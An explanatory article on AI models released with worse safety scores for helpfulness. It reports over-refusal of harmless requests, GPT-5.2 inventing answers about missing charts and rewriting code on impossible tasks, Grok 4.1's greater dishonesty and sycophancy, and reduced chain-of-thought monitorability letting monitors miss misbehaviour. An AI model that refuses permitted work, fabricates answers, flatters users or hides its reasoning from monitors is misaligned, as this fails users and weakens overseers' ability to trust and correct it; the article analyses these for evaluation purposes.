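# Releasing AI models with worse safety scores in exchange for helpfulness

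## Safety regressions and over-refusal

A safety regression occurs when a new AI model does worse than its predecessor on the same safety measure. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic release new versions of their models every few months, and they run the same tests on the old and new versions before each release. A company sometimes releases a version that does worse on a safety test because it is more helpful. The new version may write better code or refuse fewer harmless requests. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and whether such a release was reasonable often depends on how much over-refusal it removed and what harmful content the new model allows as a result.

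### Comparing a new model with the old one

A typical safety test uses prompts that ask for things the developer's policy forbids, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. The developer sends the same prompts to the old and new models, and an automated grader, often another AI model following written instructions, judges whether each answer breaks the policy. The violation rate is the share of prompts for which a model's answer breaks the policy. If the rate is 5% for the old model and 9% for the new one, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 80%, so it matters which figure a company or newspaper is quoting.

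Developers publish these results in a model card, the document that accompanies a model and sets out its capabilities, limits and safety results. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed the idea as a standard way to compare models on ethics and fairness as well as conventional performance. Cards now vary widely in length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and has chapters on subjects ranging from hacking skill to the model's own welfare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is short and refers readers to the previous model's card for safety policies and training data.

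The same safety result can look different in different developers' model cards. Google DeepMind reports only the change in violation rate since the previous model, so "+5.4pp" beside multilingual safety means that the rate rose by 5.4 percentage points from a starting level the company does not give. Anthropic reports the harmless response rate, which is the share of prompts on which the answer did not facilitate the requested harm, so a score of 95% corresponds to a violation rate of 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly uses the safe completion rate, for which higher is also better and 100% is the best score.

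These percentages do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI built its benchmark around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic also run such tests without the filters, account monitoring and other safeguards outside the model that are part of the finished product. Because prompts, graders and policies change between releases, OpenAI and Google DeepMind advise against comparing scores from different cards. Scores reliably show a regression only if the developer ran both models on the same version of the test.

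### Requests that a model should have answered

Over-refusal means refusing a request that is harmless under the developer's own policy. For example, a model might refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is dangerous for a small child, tell a crime novelist whether a pathologist would notice a certain poison, or help a chemistry teacher explain to a class why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia. If these people are who they seem to be, refusing deprives them of useful information without protecting anyone.

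Models often refuse harmless prompts because of their wording alone. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) give the example of "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which models often confuse with "How do I shoot someone?" *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a similar example, "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 models that anyone can download. One of them, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond when a user expressed pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. A later version, Llama-3.1-8B, refused about 16% of the harmless prompts referring to Jewish people in one test set.

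To measure over-refusal, testers need a second set of prompts that are harmless but close in subject to the forbidden ones. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model declines. Google calls these "unjustified refusals" in its model cards. Anthropic (2026) tested its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 on 600 requests about elections, half of them harmful (such as spreading false voting information) and half legitimate. The model responded safely to all 300 harmful requests and refused one of the 300 legitimate ones (0.33%). Its predecessor had refused none of the legitimate requests, and Anthropic put the difference within the margin of error.

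Safety scores and over-refusal rates are of little use without each other. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) points out that a model that refused everything would get the highest score if only safety were measured. The benchmarking firm's index combines the two measures, but it leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. Developers cannot leave those subjects out of their products, so they have to write policies for them. An over-refusal rate therefore partly reflects what a company has decided its model should refuse.

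### Why the two scores often move in opposite directions

A nurse, a novelist and a person planning a murder can all use the same words to ask how much insulin would be fatal, and the model can judge their intent only from the text it is given. If a developer trains the model to refuse less readily when intent is unclear, it answers more of these requests, including some from people who mean harm. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fits this pattern. It had a lower harmless response rate than recent Claude models and the lowest over-refusal rate among them.

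Safety training worsens over-refusal. The model learns from harmful requests paired with refusals, and it starts to refuse whenever it meets certain cues. Some cues are harmful in themselves, but *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that others are harmless phrases that happened to appear in the harmful examples, and that these make models refuse ordinary questions. In their experiments, Kim and Kim traced part of the over-refusal to stock refusal sentences in the training data, which led models to rely on surface wording. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), existing remedies have done little to explain why models refuse harmless questions even after training on correctly labelled examples.

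Filters outside the model involve the same choice. In its June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

A model that refuses more is not necessarily safer. Across 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relation between over-refusal and harmful answers (a correlation of −0.03, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no trade-off). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. These models came from different developers and differed in how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The trade-off applies when a developer makes a model stricter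 or looser without changing that ability. A model that distinguishes requests better can improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra.

A company's claim that it accepted a safety regression in exchange for helpfulness needs evidence, because safety scores can worsen without any drop in unjustified refusals. In the results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the multilingual violation rate rose, and unjustified refusals increased too, by 1.1 points.

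### A worked example

Suppose two models each receive the same 1,000 ambiguous requests, 950 harmless and 50 harmful. The strict model refuses 190 of the harmless requests and 45 of the harmful ones. The looser model refuses 57 harmless requests and 40 harmful ones. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity every answer to a harmful request counts as a violation.

| | Strict model | Looser model | Change |
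|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (of 950) | 190 | 57 | 133 fewer |
| Over-refusal rate | 20% | 6% | −14 points |
| Harmful requests answered (of 50) | 5 | 10 | 5 more |
| Violation rate | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

The looser model helps 133 more people and answers 5 more harmful requests, a ratio of about 27 to 1. A company could truthfully announce that it had cut needless refusals by 70%, even as a critic pointed out that the violation rate had doubled.

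The ratio of 27 to 1 depends on what share of requests are harmful, although the violation rates of 10% and 20% do not, because they are measured on harmful prompts alone. If half of the 1,000 requests were harmful, the looser model would help 70 more people and give 50 more harmful answers, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. A developer who wants to defend the looser model therefore needs to estimate how common harmful requests are among the ambiguous ones, and cannot get that estimate from a test set.

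Combined scores have the same weakness. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) treats refusal as a detection problem. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, precision is the share of refused requests that were harmful, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. By this measure, the looser model scores much higher, 0.54 against 0.32, because 190 of the strict model's 235 refusals were mistakes. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, both models would score 0.86. A combined score is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports the proportions of harmful and harmless prompts in the test.

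A violation rate gives every violating answer equal weight. Five extra answers about how to pick a lock raise it as much as five about how to culture a pathogen, so a developer may have people read the flagged answers. Google DeepMind does this to look for what it calls "egregious" material. For child safety, it also requires a model to meet fixed launch thresholds before release.

### Loosened rules, accepted side effects and unnoticed regressions

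A model can end up with a worse safety score in three ways.

A model's safety score may fall because its developer loosened a rule on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported a change that cut blocked biology requests by about 85% but kept restrictions on areas such as virology. After such a change, the score depends on which version of the policy the grader applies. A grader using the old rule would mark the model as worse, even though it may be behaving as its developer intended.

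A safety score can also drop as a side effect of other training, even though the rule stays the same. The developer sees the drop before release, judges it tolerable and releases the model. Examples are the multilingual result for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025.

In the remaining situation, the developer misses the regression in testing and learns of it later from users or outside researchers. The tests may have contained no long conversations, or no prompts in the language where the problem occurred. This is a failure of testing, and the remedy is better tests. The subject here is deliberate loosening and accepted side effects, because in both the developer knew about the worse result, or had good reason to expect it, and chose to release the model.

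Outsiders cannot always tell whether a developer accepted a side effect or failed to notice it. A figure in a card is good evidence that the developer knew about the side effect at release only if the figure was in the version published that day. Developers sometimes revise cards later. The log at the top of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card lists several revisions in the month after publication, including corrected health results.

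### Questions for judging a release

The order matters, since a poor answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly got worse? The answer should name the measure, the prompts, the policy that the grader applied, and whether the test covered the bare model or the finished product.
2. Is the drop real? A few prompts or an erratic grader can produce a change of several points between two models that behave alike.
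3. What did users gain, and did the developer measure that gain as carefully as the loss?
4. Could the developer have had the gain without the loss, through better training or a safeguard outside the model?
5. How bad are the additional violations, and how many of them will there be in actual use? Reading the answers matters more here than counting them.
6. Is the loss within a limit that the developer set before it saw the result? The comparison should reach back further than the last model, because a series of small losses can add up to a large one.
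7. Who made the decision, and could anyone whose job did not depend on the launch have stopped it?
8. What has the developer told the public and its customers, and when?
9. What is the developer watching now that the model is in use, and what finding would make it tighten the rules again or withdraw the model?

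## How to read the Gemini 2.5 Flash model card

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fast, fairly cheap model that Google released as a preview in April 2025 and made generally available in June. On Google's automated safety tests, it broke policy more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports the difference and explains why Google was not alarmed. The 26 June version is the most useful because its table covers both the preview and the full release. Google updated the card again that September, according to Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, so anyone who quotes a figure should give the version's date.

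### The safety table, row by row

Every number in the table is a change from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google writes the changes with a percent sign and calls them "absolute", meaning they are in percentage points.

| Test | April preview | June release | A plus sign means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | +4.1 | +8.7 | more violations |
| Multilingual safety | −0.49 | +1.55 | more violations |
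| Image-to-text safety | +9.6 | +12.9 | more violations |
| Tone | +10.1 | +12.7 | better tone |
| Instruction following | +30.1 | +33.5 | better performance |

Text-to-text safety covers written answers to written prompts. The June release broke policy on 87 more of every 1,000 test prompts than Gemini 2.0 Flash did. The policies forbid six kinds of content: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google gives one figure for all six, so readers cannot tell which got worse.

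Violations rose most in the image-to-text row, which covers prompts that include a picture. In the multilingual row, the preview did slightly better than Gemini 2.0 Flash and the June release did slightly worse. Google adds the words "non egregious" to the text and image results but not to the multilingual one, and does not explain why.

The tone row describes how the model sounds when it refuses. Google lists a tendency to seem "preachy" as the main remaining safety limitation of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A less preachy refusal is more pleasant to read, but it doesn't make up for a harmful answer to another prompt.

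Instruction following needs the most care, because a higher score does not prove that safety held up, even though Google describes the test as measuring the ability to follow instructions "while remaining safe". Google does not explain the scoring, but a natural method would be to count an answer as a success if it does what the user asked and breaks no policy. Under that method, a model could score much higher by answering harmless requests that its predecessor refused, even if it broke policy more often on the prompts in the safety rows. Gemini 2.5 Flash did break policy more often on those prompts.

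The safety regression grew between April and June. The April preview scored 30.1 points better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on instruction following and 4.1 points worse on text violations. The June release added only 3.4 points of instruction following and another 4.6 points of violations, which looks like a much worse trade. Other abilities moved both ways over the same period. The score on a set of hard science questions rose from 78.3% to 82.8% and one code-editing score from 51.1% to 61.9%, but competition mathematics fell from 78% to 72% and short factual questions from 29.7% to 26.9%. Someone judging the June release should therefore compare it with the April preview as well as with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

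There are two reasons to be cautious about that comparison. First, Google says it keeps revising its tests but does not say whether both columns come from the same version. The April figures match those the press had quoted weeks earlier, so Google may have copied them from an older run. Second, in its list of test settings, Google identifies the models as previews of 17 April and 20 May, which suggests that the June column describes the May preview under its new name.

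### The missing starting rate

Google does not give the violation rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it cannot be below zero, so the June release must have broken policy on at least 8.7% of the text prompts and 12.9% of the image prompts. The table does not show the actual rates or the relative increase. For text, a rise from 2% to 10.7% would make violations more than five times as common, while a rise from 30% to 38.7% would increase them by less than a third.

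The percent signs have misled readers. OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states in its AI-generated summary that the model produces "4.1% more unsafe text". Taken literally, that is a much smaller increase than 4.1 percentage points.

The table also leaves out the most severe risks, which Google assesses under a separate policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. For those, Google DeepMind relied on tests of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, reasoning that Flash was less capable and so unlikely to reach a danger level that Pro had not reached. The regression concerns what the model would write and is not evidence that it had acquired a dangerous new skill.

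### Google's reasons for accepting the result

Google argues that older models refused too much, that automated tests vary, that its reviewers found little of concern in the flagged answers, and that separate tests showed no decline. Each claim could be true, but the card omits the evidence needed to support it.

Google says its new models are more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused". Wrongful refusals did harm at the time. Techzine reported that Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, was building a platform where victims of sexual violence could record their experiences and turn them into structured reports for legal use. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview blocked this material even where developers had allowed it in the settings. That was a different Gemini model, and the update had made it stricter, but the case shows that an AI company's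 rules about sexual content can harm victims who need to describe what happened to them.

To show that Gemini 2.0 Flash refused too many harmless prompts, Google would need to report how often it and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused them. The model card doesn't include these rates, and the instruction-following score is a poor substitute because it may also reflect other improvements, such as keeping to a requested format. Even a large drop in over-refusal would explain only the gain in instruction following, not the additional safety violations.

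Results for a smaller model in the same family cast some doubt on whether Flash's safety scores had to fall as much as they did. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (July 2025) reports that instruction following rose by 32 points with step-by-step reasoning switched on, almost as much as for Flash. Text violations rose by 3.7 points, but image violations fell by 5.6. Google measured these changes against Flash-Lite's own predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so they don't prove that Flash could have done as well. They do make it harder to attribute Flash's 12.9-point rise in image violations to better instruction following alone.

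Google also says it expects its automated results to vary. Purely random variation would push some results up and others down, but the text and image rates rose in both versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers would need to know the number of prompts, and how much the score changes when Google tests the same model twice, to judge whether 8.7 points is more than noise. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval.

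A more specific version of the argument is that the automated grader made mistakes. These could explain a rise only if the grader wrongly flagged the new model more often, since equal numbers of errors would cancel out. That is quite possible, because a scene from a war novel is harder to grade than a refusal, and a model that refuses less writes more such scenes. Google could settle the point by publishing the share of false positives (harmless answers that the grader flagged) for each model.

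Google's defence rests mainly on a manual review, in which its staff read flagged answers and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. Google says the non-egregious losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. A typical request might come from a novelist who wants a convincing speech for a fascist politician in the 1930s.

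This finding combines answers that broke no rule with answers that broke one mildly. Of the 87 additional violations per 1,000 prompts, about 17 were real if 80% were false positives, and about 70 were real if only 20% were. Google's description fits both cases, although the first would be a small regression and the second a large one. The word "overwhelmingly" also leaves room for some serious violations. If 95% of the 87 were false positives or mild, about four were serious.

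Google has not published its definition of an egregious violation. The two kinds of content it mentions also differ. Its policy list forbids sexually explicit material, so some merely suggestive passages may not have been violations. The list also forbids hate speech, and anyone can copy a hateful speech written for a novel and post it without the story.

Reviewers who read only flagged answers cannot find the violations that the grader passed as safe. Google says it is working to reduce these false negatives as well as false positives, so it knows that both occur. A convincing account would cover both answers that the grader flagged and some that it passed. It would give the number of answers that people read, the share in each class, and a few examples with the harmful details removed.

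Another reason for caution is that Google DeepMind repeated this defence word for word for Flash-Lite, including the reference to historical fiction, even though that model's image violations had fallen. The defence may have been accurate both times, but a reused paragraph is weaker evidence about a particular model than a description written for it.

Google's remaining argument is based on what it calls assurance evaluations. Evaluators outside the development team run these tests and keep the prompts from the developers, so that nobody can train the model to pass. This makes the results better evidence than the developers' own tests. The evaluators found "similar safety performance" to Gemini 2.0 Flash on the content policies, including child safety, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance data when it decided on the release.

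The claim of "similar" performance is still hard to reconcile with a rise of 8.7 points on the development test. That test may have exaggerated the problem, as Google suggests. The assurance tests may instead have contained fewer of the prompts on which the new model did badly, or "similar" may include quite large differences. Google DeepMind's 2026 card for Gemini 3.8 Flash reported "similar or improved" performance on the content policies alongside a 5.4-point rise in multilingual violations on its automated tests. The claim would be more convincing if Google published both assurance rates and the largest difference it had decided beforehand to call similar.

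Google's staff have read the answers, unlike its critics, and may well be right that most of the extra violations were mild. But outsiders must take that claim on trust, and the model card gives them no way to estimate how many real violations the new model added.

### Press coverage and criticism in 2025

Critics were already complaining about Google's safety documentation before the Flash figures came out. In April 2025 Fortune reported that governance experts had criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its safety evaluations, apparently breaking promises made to the US government and at international meetings. When Google then published a six-page model card, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, called its safety information "meager". A Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate", and the company promised a fuller technical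 report with the final version of the model family.

Dataconomy reported more specific complaints from two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Thomas Woodside. Wildeford said the report was so thin, and came so long after launch, that it was impossible to verify Google's public safety commitments. Woodside pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Google had not published a report on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a spokesperson said one was "coming soon".

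Google disclosed the regression in its technical report. The technology news site TechCrunch reported the figures, and other sites summarized or rewrote its story, including Briefly in *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety* and All Global News in *Gemini AI Safety Concerns*. Both gave the increases of 4.1 and 9.6 as percentages, without the starting rates. Briefly included Google's explanation that false positives were partly responsible and its admission that the model sometimes produced content that broke the guidelines. In the technical report, Google also acknowledged a tension between following instructions on sensitive topics and keeping to its safety policies.

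The coverage was right about the direction of the change, but its figures are for the April preview and understate the regression in the version that Google made generally available in June. TechCrunch also tried the model and found that it would write essays in support of contentious ideas. Those essays are weak evidence of the violations in the table, because a one-sided political essay does not obviously fall under any of Google's six forbidden categories.

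The OECD database entry raised a different concern by presenting the figures alongside Google's plan to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls. Google's tests do not measure how a children's version would behave with those controls. But a defence based on creative writing assumes that the content is suitable for the user, and a passage that is acceptable in an adult's historical novel may be wrong for a ten-year-old. The child safety finding does not resolve the concern either if, as it appears, it refers to the policy against child sexual abuse and exploitation, because material can comply with that policy and still be unsuitable for children.

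### Did later models recover the loss?

Google has since released five more main Flash models, and their cards have nearly the same table. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) made the main change, replacing the instruction following row with one called "unjustified refusals". This measure would have helped most in judging Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its sign needs checking before anyone uses it.

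Gemini 3 Flash scored −10.4 in the new row, which means that it wrongly refused far fewer borderline prompts than Gemini 2.5 Flash, unless Google later reversed the sign. The card doesn't say whether a lower score is better. The row's name suggests that it is, because it refers to mistakes, but the description suggests the opposite, because it refers to the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe". The following July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) labelled the row "Lower is better". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* confirms this reading, since it attributes a regression in unjustified refusals to the model being more likely to refuse on sensitive topics.

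The table below adds Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) to the series. Each figure is the change in percentage points from the model in the second column. An increase is an improvement only for tone.

| Model | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | +12.7 | not given |
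| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash improved on text violations, image violations and unjustified refusals, with only a 0.1-point rise in the multilingual row. Google was therefore able to reduce unjustified refusals without a general rise in violations, at least when moving to a new generation of model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite shows the opposite trade-off to Gemini 2.5 Flash, since its text violations fell by 8.14 points compared with the previous Flash-Lite model but it refused more.

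The changes in each column cannot be reliably added up, because Google revises its tests between cards. A fall of 3.1 points on the December 2025 test does not cancel a 3.1-point rise on the test from the previous spring. Adding the changes since Gemini 2.0 Flash gives +1.1 points for text, −1.5 for multilingual and +10.6 for images. These totals would suggest that Google had recovered nearly all of the 2025 loss on text, improved slightly on the multilingual test, and still had most of the loss on images.

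The image column shows why it matters whether Google changed the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke policy on at least 12.9% of the image prompts in 2025. If Google kept the same test, Gemini 3 Flash still broke policy on at least 10.6%, and the four zeros that follow mean that no later model improved. If Google changed the test, the zeros could mean that the models now produce almost no violations on it and have no room to improve, either because the problem is solved or perhaps because the test has become too easy. A violation rate for any one of these models would help show which explanation is right.

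Google's one-sentence summaries do not settle the matter either, because their wording does not correspond to fixed amounts. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3.7 Flash "performs similarly" to its predecessor, although text violations had risen by 1.17 points. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that the model "outperforms" the previous Pro on safety, but its table shows text violations rising by 0.10 points. Google DeepMind described the 5.4-point multilingual rise in Gemini 3.8 Flash as slight, though it was larger than the 4.1-point rise that made news in 2025. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the company applied the label "non-egregious" to a rise in unjustified refusals, which are not policy violations.

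Unjustified refusals have risen in each of the last four Flash cards, but Google still calls them low. Small changes that add up in this way are called baseline drift.

Google's Gemini 4 documents don't show whether it has reversed the 2025 rise in everyday content violations. Its index lists one Gemini 4 card, for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and none for a Gemini 4 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has long chapters on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of human control, which are separate subjects from everyday content violations. To measure the change, someone would have to run Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash on the same prompts with the same grader and publish the three violation rates.

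## Other models released with worse safety scores

OpenAI and xAI have also released models that did worse than their predecessors on some of the companies' own safety tests. Of five such releases between November 2025 and November 2026, only GPT-5.2 came with an explanation that linked part of a decline in scores to helpfulness. OpenAI found that one version of it invented answers about missing images partly because it followed formatting instructions more strictly. For the other four releases, any link between greater helpfulness and lower safety scores is the reader's inference.

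### GPT-5.1 (November 2025)

GPT-5.1 came in two versions, a conversational one called GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which spends more time reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both scored worse than their predecessors on some of the company's hardest test conversations. Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and on self-harm prompts that included an image. Both versions also did worse on emotional reliance, a category for replies that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

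OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of GPT-5 Instant, one from August and one from October. GPT-5.1 Instant scored better than the August version in every category, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance. The October version is the fairer baseline because it is more recent, but the August comparison shows that GPT-5.1 Instant lost only part of the improvement made between August and October.

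OpenAI describes these regressions as "light" or "slight". Figures it published a month later show that GPT-5.1 Thinking broke policy on 25.1% of the harassment prompts, 17.6% of the hate prompts and 21.5% of the emotional reliance prompts. The rates are high because the benchmark is deliberately hard.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave some ChatGPT users the new model and others the old one. The results did not always agree with the benchmark. On emotional reliance, Thinking did worse on the benchmark but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. Instant seemed to do worse on both, though OpenAI had low confidence in the result for real users. On mental health, Instant did slightly worse on the benchmark but slightly better with real users, again with low confidence in the real-user result.

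The benchmark and A/B test results can both be right. The benchmark conversations are typically very long and include bad replies from past models in their earlier turns, so they show how a model behaves in close to the worst case. The A/B tests cover ordinary use, where bad replies are so rare that a small trial gives only a rough estimate. GPT-5.1 Thinking probably fostered less dependence among users on average, though someone who had seen only the benchmark would have concluded that it fostered more.

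Instant was more conversational, followed instructions better and was more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Thinking improved on mental health. OpenAI did not say why the other scores fell or describe the declines as a trade-off for these gains. Thinking also did worse on the emotional reliance benchmark, although OpenAI described only Instant as more conversational, so a more conversational style may not fully explain the lower scores on that benchmark.

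OpenAI released both versions and said it was working on the categories where scores had fallen. It also continued the live measurements after launch so that it could add protections if needed, such as routing sensitive conversations to a safer model. The next release, a month later, improved on every category in which Thinking had scored worse, but Instant's results were more mixed.

### GPT-5.2 (December 2025)

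OpenAI again released an Instant and a Thinking version. The table below shows scores from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), converted into violation rates, so lower is better.

| Test | 5.1 Instant | 5.2 Instant | 5.1 Thinking | 5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 10.3% | 19.8% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Harassment | 16.4% | 23.0% | 25.1% | 14.1% |
| Illicit activity | 14.7% | 17.3% | 14.4% | 4.7% |
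| Sexual content | 8.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 4.3% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 5.5% | 6.2% | 21.5% | 4.5% |
| Self-harm | 7.5% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| Mental health | 11.7% | 0.5% | 31.6% | 8.5% |
| Jailbreak test | 2.4% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

Instant got worse in five of OpenAI's eleven content categories (excluding the jailbreak test), better in five and stayed level in one. Its violation rate for hate nearly doubled. The average violation rate rose by only about 0.6 points, because an 11-point improvement on mental health offset most of the losses. An average would have made the release look almost neutral, even though a customer worried about racist abuse should judge it very differently from one worried about users in a mental health crisis.

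Thinking improved in ten categories and stayed at zero violations in the other. Because it was in the same model family and came out on the same day, Instant's worse scores are harder to see as unavoidable. But Thinking reasons before it answers, and OpenAI says this helps a model apply its policies. Getting the same scores from Instant might have meant making users wait longer.

For the jailbreak test, OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with requests for forbidden content and left out examples that all its models had handled safely. Instant's failure rate rose from 2.4% to 12.2%, though the October version of GPT-5 Instant had failed 15% of the time. OpenAI investigated the failures and attributed some to errors by the automated grader. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some illicit requests, which it promised to investigate for future updates. It did not say how many failures were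 of each kind.

#### Sexualized text

In separate internal tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualized text. This doesn't appear in the table, where Instant's violation rate for sexual content fell by a point.

OpenAI said its testing suggested that the change did not affect content involving minors, but Instant's violation rate in that category rose from 4.3% to 6.5%. OpenAI warns that its results vary somewhat from run to run, so the 2.2-point increase may be noise. The card doesn't explain the increase, although this is the category where readers would most want an explanation.

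OpenAI treated the model's fewer refusals of adult content as a problem to contain, though a company could have presented them as a benefit to adults. It added safeguards in ChatGPT "intended to mitigate this behavior", and said that its existing protections were working for users it knew to be minors. It was also starting to roll out a system that predicts a user's age, to extend those protections to accounts that probably belong to minors. OpenAI describes these safeguards as part of ChatGPT, so products that other companies build on the model may not have them.

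#### Invented answers

OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or what the model did. In one test, OpenAI removes the charts from questions about them and checks whether the model answers anyway. When the prompt required a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 Thinking gave an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. An analyst who forgot to attach a sales chart could receive a plausible number with no sign that the model had made it up.

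OpenAI explained that the model had to choose between following the instruction and declining to answer, and that it prioritized the instruction. The company said that deciding how strictly to prioritize instruction following is one of many potential trade-offs in aligning AI. This is the clearest statement by either company that a safety loss came from a quality users want.

OpenAI acknowledged that the explanation covers only part of the loss. When the prompt allowed a looser format, the rate still rose from 34.1% to 54%. Something other than strict formatting must have caused that 20-point rise, and it probably also contributed to the 54.5-point rise under strict formatting.

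Deception also rose from 17.6% to 25.6% in a set of coding tasks designed to be impossible. GPT-5.2 Thinking tended to write the missing program from scratch in some of these, where the task did not match the code it was given. OpenAI called this unintended but "arguably benign", since the model was trying to do what the user wanted and did not falsely claim success.

In trials with real users before release, the deception rate fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Most users therefore probably encountered less deception than before, while those who forgot to include an attachment encountered more.

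#### A later finding about the model's reasoning

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5 Thinking. A model is more monitorable if its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, makes signs of misbehaviour easier to find. Developers use other AI models as monitors to read this reasoning. OpenAI added the finding to the web version of the card on 24 April 2026, more than four months after release. On inspection, some of the drop in monitorability seemed to come from the way the test scored answers, but in one group of tests the monitor had missed real misbehaviour.

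This weakens an earlier result. OpenAI had measured deception in real use with monitors that read the chain of thought, and reported a slightly lower rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for GPT-5. If the newer model's reasoning reveals less, the monitors may have caught less of its deception. The much larger improvement over GPT-5.1 is harder to explain this way, though OpenAI did not compare the monitorability of those two models.

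#### A trade in the other direction

GPT-5.2 Thinking became safer on hacking and computer security but slightly less helpful. On requests from real traffic, its compliance with OpenAI's policy rose from 86.6% to 96.6%. OpenAI also found that its answers became minimally less concrete for harmless security questions and slightly less concrete for questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. OpenAI measured both safety and helpfulness here, which it had not done for Instant's lower scores on hate and harassment.

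### Grok 4.1 (November 2025)

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.1 in a version that reasons before answering and one that replies directly. Both lied more often than Grok 4 in tests and agreed more readily with users who were wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |

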